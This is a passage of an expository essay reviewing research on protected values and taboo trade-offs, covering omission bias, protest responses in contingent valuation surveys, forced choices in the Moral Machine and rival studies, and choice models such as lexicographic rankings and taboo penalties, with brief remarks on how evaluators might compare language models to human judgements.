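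Someone who only wanted to keep as many species as possible would open the dam even if doing so destroyed 19 species. Many people set a much lower limit, and some would not open it if it destroyed even one. People with a protected value for species set lower limits than people without one.

This link between protected values and omission bias has held up well. Baron and Leshner found it again, with a correlation of −0.35 between the share of a person's values that were protected and the average limit. Baron and Ritov (2009) also found it in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*. They changed people's apparent emotional responses without changing their protected values or their omission bias, which suggests that the bias does not come simply from getting upset. A preregistered replication by Jamison and colleagues (2020), *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*,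 covers omission bias but not its link to protected values. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, records that the study's 313 participants again rated harm as more immoral when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act.

Researchers turn each limit into a score by dividing it by the harm from doing nothing. A person who would cause at most 5 extinctions to prevent 20 scores 0.25. A low score doesn't imply insensitivity to quantity, although researchers often read it that way. This person may be weighing the numbers at a clear exchange rate, counting an extinction she causes as four times as bad as one she allows. Only someone who answers zero, however many species are at risk, is ignoring quantity.

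### One dam, two formats

Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, suspected that the question format produced part of the result. They gave 74 students the river problem and two others, about food for refugee camps and the logging of old forests. Half the students named the largest loss they would accept, as in Ritov and Baron's open format. The other half answered yes or no at five levels of loss. In the river problem, they said whether they would open the dam if it killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. A student's score was the largest loss they said yes to, as a proportion of the harm from doing nothing. All the students then said which values they considered protected.

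Students with more protected values accepted smaller losses in the open format (r = −0.57) but larger ones in the yes-or-no format (r = 0.38). Protected values on unrelated subjects, such as imprisoning people for their political views, predicted the scores only weakly in either format. The difference therefore seems to come more from the students' feelings about fish, forests and refugees than from a general preference for moral rules.

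Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model makes the dam decision the way people who regard species as protected do. In the open format, those people stop at 4 extinctions on average and everyone else stops at 10. In the yes-or-no format, they stop at 14 and everyone else still stops at 10. These figures are hypothetical, but the differences between the groups run in the same directions as in the experiment. Now suppose the model is willing to open the dam for up to 14 extinctions. It appears to care less about species than either group when compared with the open answers, but it matches the people with protected values when compared with the yes-or-no answers.

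Testing the model in the same format as the people would make the comparison fairer. But the evaluator would still learn only that the two agree in that format, and they might disagree in the other one.

Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. A question about whether to open the dam at all draws attention to the act and to the step from no harm to some harm. Five questions about the same act that vary only the number draw attention to the balance of losses, and also suggest that the researcher expects some trade. People with protected values care more than others about both things, so their answers shift further in whichever direction the question points. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, having decided to sell, may insist on the best price out of the same respect for it.

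Bartels and Medin started with this explanation and correctly predicted the reversal, which counts in its favour, but the experiment did not measure attention. The scoring also allows another explanation. Someone who says yes at all five levels gets the top score, 0.9, for "sensitivity" to quantity, although her answer never changes with the quantity. A footnote in the paper credits Baron with this objection. If many students with protected values answered this way, they may have been following a rule about action after all, feeling bound to save the 20 species however great the loss downstream.

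The reversal is also less secure than the result in the open format. It rests on about 37 students, and Baron and Ritov failed to reproduce it in an internet experiment, according to *Attending to Moral Values*, a review by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, including Bartels and Medin. The reviewers don't know why the replication failed.

### Changes of wording and context

Experiments described by Iliev and colleagues provide better support for the attention account. When asked whether it is less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, people with protected values gave an answer that depended on quantity in only 38% of cases, compared with 48% for people without them. When asked whether it is worse for the harm to happen twice than once, people with protected values gave such an answer in 84% of cases, compared with 74% for people without them.

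The two questions are logically equivalent, so this result meets the strict test for incoherence, at least for the groups as a whole. It would also be wrong to call either group "insensitive to quantity", because people with protected values were the less sensitive group under one wording and the more sensitive group under the other, as in the two dam formats.

Bartels (2008) found that people's judgements also depend on context, shifting towards moral rules when it draws attention to violations and towards costs and benefits when it draws attention to outcomes. In one of the experiments, as Iliev and colleagues describe it, participants read about two officials facing an epidemic. Rich orders a vaccination that he knows will kill 480 children. Julie refuses to kill any child with the vaccine, and 600 die of the disease. When participants judged each decision separately, those with protected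 values were less likely than others to approve of harmful action. When they saw both decisions on one page, both groups strongly preferred the one that saved more children.

Some evaluators ask people to rate one answer, and others ask them to pick the better of two. For protected values, the choice of format may largely determine whether the human standard looks like a rule or a calculation.

In a study reported by Iliev and colleagues, participants chose among three plans for dividing money between two good causes, such as saving children from starvation and saving mammal species from extinction. One plan, the decoy, was slightly worse for both causes than one of the others. It should have made no difference, but it drew people towards the plan that beat it, as similar decoys do when people choose cars. The effect was equally strong whether participants held neither, one or both of the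 causes as protected. If a protected value alone had decided their choice, people would have picked whichever plan served that value best and ignored the decoy.

### Duties to act

A protected value may also demand action. Tanner and Medin (2004) gave 78 students four environmental problems in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, a study that seems to contradict Ritov and Baron. In one problem, polluted water has put 720 children at risk. A vaccination campaign would save 240 of them for certain, while doing nothing gives a one-third chance that all 720 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that none will. For other students, vaccination was the gamble and doing nothing had the certain outcome. The researchers also described the outcomes either as children saved or as children harmed.

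The two options, one certain and one a gamble, are equally good on average. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and to gamble when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. This framing effect is a useful test of firmness because the facts stay the same. The table shows how often students chose to act.

| Students | Saved: acting is certain | Saved: acting is a gamble | Harmed: acting is certain | Harmed: acting is a gamble |
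|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few protected values | 69% | 13% | 31% | 69% |
| Many protected values | 80% | 56% | 69% | 58% |

The choices of students with few protected values closely followed the framing. Students with many preferred to act in all four versions, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. They chose the active option 66% of the time overall, compared with 45% for the other group. This is good evidence of consistency, but the table covers only 52 students, with about five in each cell of the top row and eight in each cell of the bottom row.

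The two studies probably measured different values. Ritov and Baron's participants had a protected value if they endorsed a prohibition, saying that causing a harm was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Tanner and Medin counted students who endorsed a duty, agreeing that people should take a helpful action, such as vaccinating the children, "no matter how small the benefits". As one would expect, students who believed in a duty to vaccinate chose to vaccinate. The reasons students gave fit this reading. They mentioned an obligation to act in about 37% of cases when they chose to act, but a prohibition in only 13% when they chose not to.

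Knowing that someone has a protected value for children's health therefore isn't enough to predict what they will do about a risky vaccine. The evaluator also has to know whether the person thinks nobody may harm a child or everybody must help one. The same caution applies when testing AI models for omission bias.

Prohibitions may be rarer than the dam question implies. Tanner and Medin mention an unpublished study in which they used the open format and again found more omission bias among people with protected values. But when participants explained why they would not give up 100 square miles of a national park to save 1,000 square miles of forest elsewhere, they seldom said it was forbidden. They said the park might have historical and sentimental value, or that they had an obligation to protect parks from loggers. The researchers regarded the two forests as interchangeable apart from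 their size, but some participants did not.

A larger follow-up narrowed the claim about framing. In *Influence of deontological versus consequentialist orientations on act choices and framing effects*, Tanner, Medin and Iliev (2007) surveyed 248 people online, nearly all from Switzerland and Germany. They measured separately how much people cared about duties and about consequences. The two were almost unrelated (r = 0.03), so someone can care a great deal about both. Protected values were correlated with concern for duties (r = 0.55) but not with concern for consequences.

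People with strong protected values again preferred to act, but only those who also cared little about consequences were immune to framing. Those who cared about consequences showed large framing effects. Tanner and colleagues suggest that the students who resisted framing in the earlier study mostly belonged to the first group. They also report that the usual framing effect did not appear in a scenario about sick elderly people, unlike in the environmental scenarios.

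### Giving the trade another name

The framing experiments kept the facts fixed, but politicians and advertisers who want people to accept a trade can also change the facts they present. Tetlock found that redescribing a taboo trade-off as routine or tragic often persuades people to accept it, and he calls moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

Iliev and colleagues describe one such study, of people who firmly opposed a market in human organs. The experimenter told them that organs would be sold only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, which sets a life against a life. The experimenter added that poor people would get help paying for transplants and that safeguards would stop them from selling organs out of need. After hearing this, 40% changed their minds.

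A market that shuts out the desperate and pays for poor patients differs from the one the opponents first had in mind. They may have objected to exploitation all along, and dropped the objection when the exploitation was removed. The study shows that people will give up an apparently absolute refusal for the right reasons, but it doesn't show that describing the same facts under a new name would have been enough. After hearing the best case the experimenter could make for such a market, 60% still said no.

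If a benchmark question is only "Should people be allowed to sell their organs?", each respondent fills in the missing details, and two people who refuse may be refusing different things. An evaluator would learn more by adding the details than by repeating the question. Evaluators should also give models the details, because a model that accepts the organ market once the safeguards are described is doing what 40% of the opponents did.

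### How much firmness is left?

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but many refusals in their experiments were firmer than that. About a third of answers in Experiment 2 were still absolute when people had nine other statements to choose from, even after the researchers excluded anyone who also ticked a statement that allowed exceptions. In Experiment 4, people still held two thirds of the refusals they reconsidered, even after trying to find an exception. In the wheat experiment, more than half of the answers from people with protected values were rejections even when the benefit was certain and the risk was one in ten million.

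Protected values also seem to direct attention before anyone asks for a moral judgement. In an experiment that Iliev and colleagues describe, people read a sentence about abortion in Europe that contained an arbitrary number, then guessed what percentage of American women had had an abortion. People's guesses usually drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, but those who found abortion impermissible in all circumstances showed almost no drift. They were guessing a statistic, so the experiment didn't directly measure what they would trade. But the result is hard to explain if they were only posturing on the questionnaire.

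Every trade-off in these experiments was hypothetical, and most of the participants were students. Baron and Leshner say that their results don't predict behaviour. Iliev and colleagues observe that an undergraduate and a Greenpeace activist can tick the same box about old-growth forests and lead very different lives. The activist has spent years acting on that answer, which the student has perhaps never had to do.

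The available evidence on committed people is also mixed. According to Iliev and colleagues, the reversal between "less" and "more" also appeared among Palestinians who endorsed jihadist violence, so wording can affect even deeply committed people. They also cite interviews with members of Hamas, who would not readily set aside a suicide attack to care for a sick parent, but would readily give it up if a roadside bomb would achieve the same goal. These interviewees were firm about the goal but flexible about the means, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if protected values were simply rules about actions.

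## What happens to refusals when people are made to choose?

The experiments on protected values let people answer "never" and recorded that answer. Many larger collections of human trade-offs contain few refusals or none. Economists who put a money value on a wetland or a vaccine usually ask for a price and set aside the people who reject the question. The Moral Machine, a website that gathered almost 40 million decisions about driverless cars, offered only two outcomes. An evaluator who takes reference judgements from data like these needs to know how the researchers handled refusals.

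### People who won't name a price

Governments often compare the costs and benefits of a project in money. Cleaner lakes have no market price, so economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say how much they would pay for such a good or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. According to Iliev and colleagues, researchers first ran into protected values in these surveys. Some people said that no amount of money could make up for the loss of a natural area, and rejected the offer of compensation as a bribe. People also offered to pay about as much for a single Ontario lake as for every lake in the province.

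Economists call an answer that rejects the question a protest response. These are often hard to spot, because many protesters enter zero, as would someone who doesn't care about the good. Researchers therefore ask people why they entered zero, and sort the responses into protests and "true zeros". Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 valuation studies and found no standard way to do this. Most researchers treat "I can't afford it" as a true zero and objections to taxes as protests, but they disagree about many other reasons. In one study, people struggled to put a price on pain or on their child's safety, and the researchers classed such difficulty as a true zero, which would record a parent who couldn't price her child's safety as thinking it is worth nothing.

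Estimates of how common protests are depend on whether they are measured as a share of all answers or only of zeros. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, cite a meta-analysis of 157 studies in which protests averaged 18% of all answers and reached 59%. Rankin and Robinson report that protests made up 50% to 73% of the zeros in several studies. In the health survey *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, only 14.8% of respondents entered zero, but between 53.5% (in the UK) and 78.6% (in Hungary) of those zeros were protests. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, by contrast, 353 of 645 people declined to contribute to a conservation fund, and at least 264 of them were counted as true zeros, mostly because they said they couldn't afford it or already gave to another cause.

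Protest rates are also a poor guide to how many people hold protected values. In the infectious disease survey, 57.3% of the people who entered zero said the system was the government's job. They objected to paying for it themselves but may not have objected to pricing health. Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. Among those who protested with a zero, about a fifth chose the reason closest to a protected value, that animal welfare "is a moral question and cannot be regulated with money". The researchers had already excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans, who seem especially likely to refuse to trade an animal's welfare for a lower price.

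### Dropping protesters or counting them as zero

Once researchers have identified the protesters, the usual treatment is to remove them. Suppose that 100 people say what they would pay to protect a forest. Sixty offer €50 on average, 20 give true zeros and 20 protest by entering zero. (These figures are hypothetical.) If the protests count as zeros, the average is €30. If the researcher drops them, the same €3,000 is spread over 80 people and the average rises to €37.50. In general, when a share p of the sample protests with a zero, dropping the protesters multiplies the average by:

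1 / (1 − p)

At the average protest rate of 18%, this would raise the estimate by 22%. At 59%, the highest rate in the meta-analysis, the estimate would rise to about 2.4 times its original size.

Counting protesters' answers as zero assumes the forest is worth nothing to them, while dropping them in effect assumes they would pay what everyone else pays on average. Neither assumption fits someone who thinks the forest is beyond price.

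Dropping protesters also changes the sample. Protesters in the infectious disease survey were older, poorer and less educated than the remaining respondents, and the researchers still excluded them from the estimates. Because of this problem, Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen analysed full data sets from 38 surveys for *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*. They warn that simply excluding protesters can bias the sample and make estimates from different surveys impossible to compare. An expert panel including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow feared that such exclusions could leave only "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

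The formula above works only if every protester enters zero, and many don't. Most researchers never find this out, because they ask only people who enter zero for their reasons. Frey and Pirscher asked nearly everyone. Protesters made up 8.7% of the sample when they counted only people who entered zero and gave a protest reason, but 32.3% when they counted everyone who gave a protest reason, regardless of the sum entered. About three quarters of the people who objected to the question had therefore not entered zero, and an ordinary survey would have treated most of their answers as genuine valuations. Twenty people entered sums like 9999999 for at least one product. Where they explained that they meant to express a high value, the researchers reduced their answers to €30 or €100, the highest sums that anyone else had given.

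This probably explains some of the conflicting evidence about how excluding protesters affects estimates. Rankin and Robinson report that samples without protesters give higher estimates, as expected when protesters bid zero. But Frey and Pirscher cite a study in which including the protest bids raised the estimate by 46%. If protesters offer larger sums than other people, removing them lowers the average.

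Some economists try to correct the estimate statistically. A Heckman selection model estimates how likely each kind of person is to protest and adjusts the result accordingly. Multiple imputation replaces each missing price with several plausible ones based on the rest of the data, and one study in the review found that it left less bias than the Heckman model. These corrections can help when, for example, protesters are older than average and older people tend to pay less. But both methods estimate the price a protester would have given, and someone who holds a protected value may not have such a price.

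### Why economists prefer yes-or-no questions

Instead of asking people to name a sum, a researcher can ask whether they would vote for a programme that costs each household €40. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation* that a single question of this kind has become the preferred format, mainly because it is "incentive compatible", meaning that people do best by answering honestly. This holds only if respondents believe that the survey will influence the decision and that everyone will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. The disadvantage is that each answer gives very little information, since a yes to €40 shows only that the programme is worth at least €40 to that person.

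Economists also hoped that yes-or-no questions would draw fewer protests. Rankin and Robinson report that open questions about price produce many protest zeros, and that some researchers expect yes-or-no questions to produce the fewest. People are used to voting and to buying things at a set price, and they can say no to a tax without rejecting the whole survey. Baron and Leshner also describe the format as a technique for overcoming refusals.

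But fewer visible protests don't imply fewer objections. In a vote on whether to pay €40 for a forest, someone who votes no because nobody should put a price on a forest gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is worth less than €40. A yes can likewise come from someone who would pay any price or from someone who would pay at most €41. In the Australian bird survey, people could accept or reject a price, and more than half of the sample rejected it and named no other sum, so the researchers still had to ask them why.

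People who say yes to any price cause a different problem. Researchers ask different people about different prices and plot the share who say yes against the price. They can calculate average willingness to pay as the area under that curve. If 20% of people say yes at every price, the curve never falls below 20%. The average then depends on the highest price the researchers chose, because each €100 added to that price raises the average by at least €20.

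### Forty million forced choices

Contingent valuation surveys leave some record of people who object. The Moral Machine recorded no objections, because its designers used a forced choice, with no way to decline, call the options equal or reject the question. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Staying on course would kill one group of one to five characters, and swerving would kill another. The only task was to click on the better outcome.

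People judged 13 dilemmas per session. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally and whether they were humans or pets. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. The difference between younger and older characters was 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the younger group in about three out of four such dilemmas. People also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

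Nearly all these dilemmas are tragic trade-offs, since they set human lives against other human lives. (Humans against pets is the main exception.) None involves money, so the Moral Machine can't show how people would choose between a child and a sum of money. The likely objection is also different, because a person who refuses to answer may well accept that someone has to die but object to using age or sex to decide who.

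The published averages can't show how many participants felt this way. If half of them always spared the young and the other half ignored age, the younger group would survive 75% of the time, the same as if every participant favoured the young in three dilemmas out of four. A single session also reveals little about one person, because only two of its 13 dilemmas focused on age. Anyone who found the exercise offensive could close the page, and their objection would go unrecorded.

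### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how adding an option to treat lives equally changes people's answers. They asked samples designed to resemble the US and British populations how driverless cars should be programmed. One group of 1,129 had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Another group of 1,223 could also say that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

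When one group had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when a second group could also choose to treat them equally, 97.9% did. Only about 26 people in the second group expressed a preference between men and women, and a researcher who dropped the "equal" answers would have had to estimate the public's preference from those 26. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

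In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 people had to choose between two cars, and 89.9% preferred the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over the one that also considered who the people were.

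In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that their participants could not state a preference for equality, but point out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine factors instead of near the top.

They also argue that Bigman and Gray's wording made equality look too attractive. The first two options in the main study mention killing, but the option to treat people equally doesn't. They say it would be just as accurate to offer a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The more neutral wording in the second study seems to have mattered, since the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But it fell by only about five points on the question about men and women,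 so wording can't explain that result.

The reply also reports new data from a page that Moral Machine users could open after their 13 decisions. The page had a slider for each factor, which users could set to the middle if they thought the factor should make no difference. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for sex and for fitness was the middle. For age, most still favoured the young. Social status produced the clearest conflict, because the same users had favoured high-status characters in their choices but now said status shouldn't count. Awad and colleagues suggest that people would probably be unhappy to see a car act on that bias.

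The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's own earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analysing the sliders that people moved, and found the same pattern. The users had also just finished 13 dilemmas in which they couldn't call anyone equal.

The two teams therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to save more lives and, when given the option, to ignore sex, fitness and status. They differ mainly on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while most Moral Machine users favoured the young on the sliders. An evaluator who tests a language model on these dilemmas, as several researchers have done, could fairly treat "save more people" as a human preference, but it is much harder to justify treating "save the woman"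 as one, even though forced choices support it.

### What "equally" leaves open

Even people who choose equal treatment haven't said what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the option expresses impartiality, a rule about what to ignore. Suppose a car will hit a woman unless it swerves and hits a man. Three different rules would ignore their sex, and who dies depends on which one the car follows. It could stay on course, which kills the woman, choose at random, which gives each of them an even chance, or alternate between staying on course and swerving from one accident to the next.

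Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that people who want equality want a random choice. Paulo and colleagues tested this by offering random choice, alternation or staying on course as the third option in dilemmas about age, status and sex. Impartiality was again the main preference, but staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it. This resembles the omission bias found in the dam experiments, although here the same number of people die either way.

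The respondents declined to rank the victims but accepted a procedure for deciding between them, so their answers are refusals only in a limited sense. An evaluator who codes "treat them equally" as a refusal would miss that they accepted a procedure. Coding it as indifference would also be wrong for many respondents, because they evidently mind if the car picks by sex, and someone indifferent between the two victims shouldn't.

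### One sample, three results

In an invented example of a taboo trade-off, 100 people decide whether a hospital should save a patient's life or keep a large sum of money. Forty choose the life, 15 choose the money and 45 refuse. When the researcher tells the 45 that they must choose, 40 pick the life and 5 pick the money.

| Treatment of the 45 refusals | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
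| Drop them | 73% choose the life (40 of 55) | What do people choose if they are willing to make this choice? |
| Force them | 80% choose the life (80 of 100) | What would people choose if they had no way out? |
| Keep them | 40 life, 15 money, 45 refuse | How do people respond when they are free to refuse? |

All three results are correct, but they answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to report one in place of another. A headline that "73% of people would save the life" would be wrong about this sample, because only 40% said they would when they were free to refuse, and 80% said so when they had to choose.

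Dropping the refusals also amounts to assuming that the 45 refusers would split like everyone else, with about 33 choosing the life and 12 the money. But when made to choose, they chose the life more often than that. A researcher who never made them choose would know only that the share for the life was between 40% and 85%, depending on what the refusers would have done.

The forced result includes the most votes, but it combines 40 people who were content to choose the life with 40 who first objected to the question. It is also complete only if nobody leaves. If 20 of the refusers had closed the survey when the researcher pressed them, the forced result would cover only 80 people and would again leave out some of those who objected most strongly.

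### Should people have to choose?

Many real decisions can't be avoided. A car that can't stop in time will hit someone, and a hospital that can't agree on its budget will still treat some patients and not others. Baron and Leshner note that nobody can spend everything on a single protected value, and that if people hold conflicting absolute values, no decision based on their stated values is possible. An official who has to decide may reasonably want to know which option people would find less bad, even if those people would rather not say.

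Refusal can also hide a preference. In the invented example, 40 of the 45 refusers favoured the life once they had to choose. Some refusals may not reflect a moral position. Two studies in Rankin and Robinson's review found more protests among parents, which the researchers attributed to parents having little time and wanting an easy way out of the survey. Concern for children's welfare might also explain it, and the refusal alone doesn't show which reason a parent had.

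Forced choices can reveal something that people don't report directly. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues made people choose quickly between moral concerns, for example by asking whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. In their first study, 75 students each made 160 such choices. The ranking of concerns based on each student's choices matched the ranking from a standard questionnaire only moderately (an average rank correlation of about 0.5). In a later study, the choices explained differences in political attitudes that the questionnaire did not. But nobody in these studies could refuse to choose, and none of the choices weighed a life against money, so the studies don't show that a reluctant answer to a taboo trade-off is equally informative.

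The case against forcing people to choose starts from Bigman and Gray's result. A forced choice records which way someone leans but not how much the difference matters to them. If most people would rather ignore sex but lean slightly towards saving women when pressed, the data will show an overwhelming preference for saving women. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

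The argument that real decisions can't be declined is also weaker than it looks. Even when a self-driving car has to hit somebody, it doesn't have to consider the victims' sex, and Bigman and Gray point out that it could lack the ability to detect it. Hospitals can use waiting lists, hold lotteries or ask for more money. A forced choice is realistic only if it includes the real decision-maker's options, and one of those is often to decide on some other basis.

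Another objection to discarding refusals is that they may be the most important thing people have to say. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, criticises cost-benefit analysis for ignoring the idea that some goods are higher than others and that certain trades between them are forbidden. If 45 people in 100 think a hospital shouldn't weigh a life against money, a policymaker would presumably want to know that before announcing that 80% support the treatment.

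Neither case justifies using a single format for everything. A researcher can let people refuse, ask why, and then ask the refusers what they would choose if someone had to decide. This would produce all three results in the table from one sample. The order matters because a person who has already made a forced choice may find it awkward to reject the question afterwards. When forced to choose, some refusers will give a considered view of the lesser evil, while others will click on anything to reach the next page. Asking for their reasons again is probably the only easy way to tell them apart.

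## Can a refusal be expressed as a number?

Researchers who keep refusals in their data have to represent them in a form they can calculate with. Choice modellers, who estimate from people's choices how much each feature of an option matters, have several ways to do this, and each leads to a different prediction of what the same person would choose next.

### Infinite weight

Taken literally, "no price is high enough" means that the exchange rate is infinite. Baron and Leshner describe protected values this way and point out the problems this creates for arithmetic. If 99 people would each pay €50 to save a forest and one more says its value is infinite, the average is infinite whatever the other 99 say, so one person decides for everybody. If someone else places an infinite value on the hospital that would otherwise get the money, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is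 undefined, so the stated values can't produce a decision.

An infinite weight also misdescribes most people who hold a protected value. If one death is an infinite loss, a policy that kills a thousand people is no worse than a policy that kills one, and hardly anyone who refuses to trade lives for money believes that.

### A strict ranking

A strict ranking avoids this problem by comparing options on the protected value first and using money only to break ties. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Someone who ranks this way prefers one death to two at any cost, and picks the cheaper of two policies that cause the same number of deaths.

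However, she has no exchange rate. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* explains that a person with a strict ranking is never indifferent between two different bundles of goods, so marginal rates of substitution are meaningless and no utility function can represent her preferences.

A modeller may not notice that someone ranks lives strictly above money, because a high enough finite price for a life will reproduce that person's answers to any limited list of prices. Survey questions about risk can reveal the difference, because the risks can be as small as the researcher likes. At any finite price for a life, some reduction in risk is too small to be worth €1 million, but a person with a strict ranking would still insist on paying. Many people in the wheat experiment accepted a tiny risk to a protected value, which a strict ranking would have ruled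 out.

Randomness can also make ordinary weighing look like a strict ranking. The standard tool for analysing such surveys is the logit model, which assumes that people choose according to finite weights plus some random variation. Rouwendal and Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that this model is compatible with choices that look lexicographic. For example, if everyone taking a 14-question survey has a 95% chance of choosing the safer option on each question, about half will choose it every time.

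Even a real pattern can have several causes. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, give the example of drivers who never choose a toll road. One driver may care so much about money that no time saving in the survey was large enough, another may have got bored and started clicking the same answer, and a third may oppose tolls on principle. A weighting model should include the first driver's answers but not the bored driver's, and a researcher generally can't tell them apart without asking the drivers afterwards. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, suggest that people who never trade in health surveys may simply not have been offered the right trade-offs, and examine whether further questions help.

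### A threshold

Some people trade up to a point and then stop. The owner of a forest might sell parts of it until 1,000 hectares remain, and refuse every offer after that. She has an ordinary exchange rate between forest and money only while more than 1,000 hectares remain.

Modellers can estimate thresholds from people's choices without asking people to state them. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) does this for travel. It estimates lower and upper thresholds for journey time and cost, and allows some of the upper thresholds to vary with demographic characteristics.

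To find out whether the forest owner has a threshold, a researcher would have to raise the offer. A higher price per hectare should persuade her to sell more if she is weighing hectares against money, but if she has a threshold, she will stop at 1,000 hectares whatever the price. The researcher needs many answers from each person because people's thresholds differ. The share of a sample willing to sell will therefore decline smoothly as the forest shrinks, much as it would if everybody were weighing.

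### Ignoring the money

People who refuse to trade may be ignoring the cost entirely. Choice modellers call this "attribute non-attendance" and represent it by setting the weight on money to zero. This explanation is popular, and some studies have concluded that 61% or 90% of their respondents ignored cost.

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that the usual method exaggerates these figures. It sorts people into groups whose weight on cost must be either zero or one other value that the model estimates. If half of a sample gives cost a weight of 10 and the other half gives it a weight of 1, the model may well put the second half in the zero group, because 1 is much closer to 0 than to 10. When they let the weights vary more freely in three data sets, the share of people who seemed to ignore a feature fell considerably,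 in some cases to zero.

The error matters because a small weight on money gives a high but finite price, while a zero weight makes the exchange rate infinite, which brings back the problem with averages.

A single question can separate people who ignore money from people with a strict ranking. If two policies cause the same number of deaths and one is cheaper, someone with a strict ranking will choose the cheaper one, while someone who ignores money will have no preference.

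### A finite penalty

The models so far leave out people who will trade a protected value for money but hate doing so. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, proposed a model for them. It keeps the ordinary weights and adds a taboo penalty, which lowers an option's utility when it gains an ordinary good at the expense of a protected one:

V = w1 × lives saved − w2 × money spent + τ × I

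Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is the size of the penalty, which should be negative, and I is an indicator that switches the penalty on or off:

I = 1 if the option saves fewer lives and costs less than the alternative

I = 0 otherwise

The indicator triggers the penalty only when an option gives up lives to save money. Giving up money to save lives doesn't trigger it, and neither does an option that is better on both counts or worse on both. A policy that costs more and kills more people is terrible, but it doesn't trigger the penalty because it doesn't trade lives for money.

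The model applies the penalty to a pair of goods, so it can block some inferences that a single scale of value would require. Chorus and colleagues give the example of a government that will spend €2 million on dikes to save one life, and will also torture a suspected terrorist to save one life. On a single scale, it should then also be willing to torture him to prevent €2 million of property damage. Most people would reject this conclusion, and a penalty on trading human dignity for money would explain how they can still accept both premises.

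The penalty is also finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Chorus and colleagues mention a study of organ donation in which offering people money made them less inclined to donate, but offering much more had a positive effect. A fixed penalty would produce this pattern, because the first euro triggers the whole penalty but does little to offset it.

### Telling the models apart

The table shows how someone would choose under each model if their choices had no random variation. "Finite weights" means the ordinary weighting model with no penalty.

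| Model | Same harm, different cost | Slightly more harm for an ever larger saving | Much more harm for an ever larger saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Picks the cheaper option | Always refuses | Always refuses |
| Threshold | Picks the cheaper option | Accepts at some price if still within the limit | Always refuses beyond the limit |
| Ignoring money | Has no preference | Always refuses | Always refuses |
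| Finite weights | Picks the cheaper option | Accepts at a low price | Accepts at a price proportional to the harm |
| Taboo penalty | Picks the cheaper option | Accepts only at a high price | Accepts at a price that rises slowly with the harm |

Researchers can't distinguish between these models by asking only whether people would accept 5,000 more deaths to save €5 each, because a "no" is compatible with all of them. They have to vary the harm and the saving separately, include very small harms, and add a few questions in which only the cost differs.

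### The first test of the penalty

Chorus and colleagues tested their model on 99 Dutch car commuters in February 2017. Each commuter said whether they supported or opposed each of 16 versions of a national road scheme. A scheme could raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Nine of the 16 versions contained at least one taboo trade-off, such as lower tax and more deaths.

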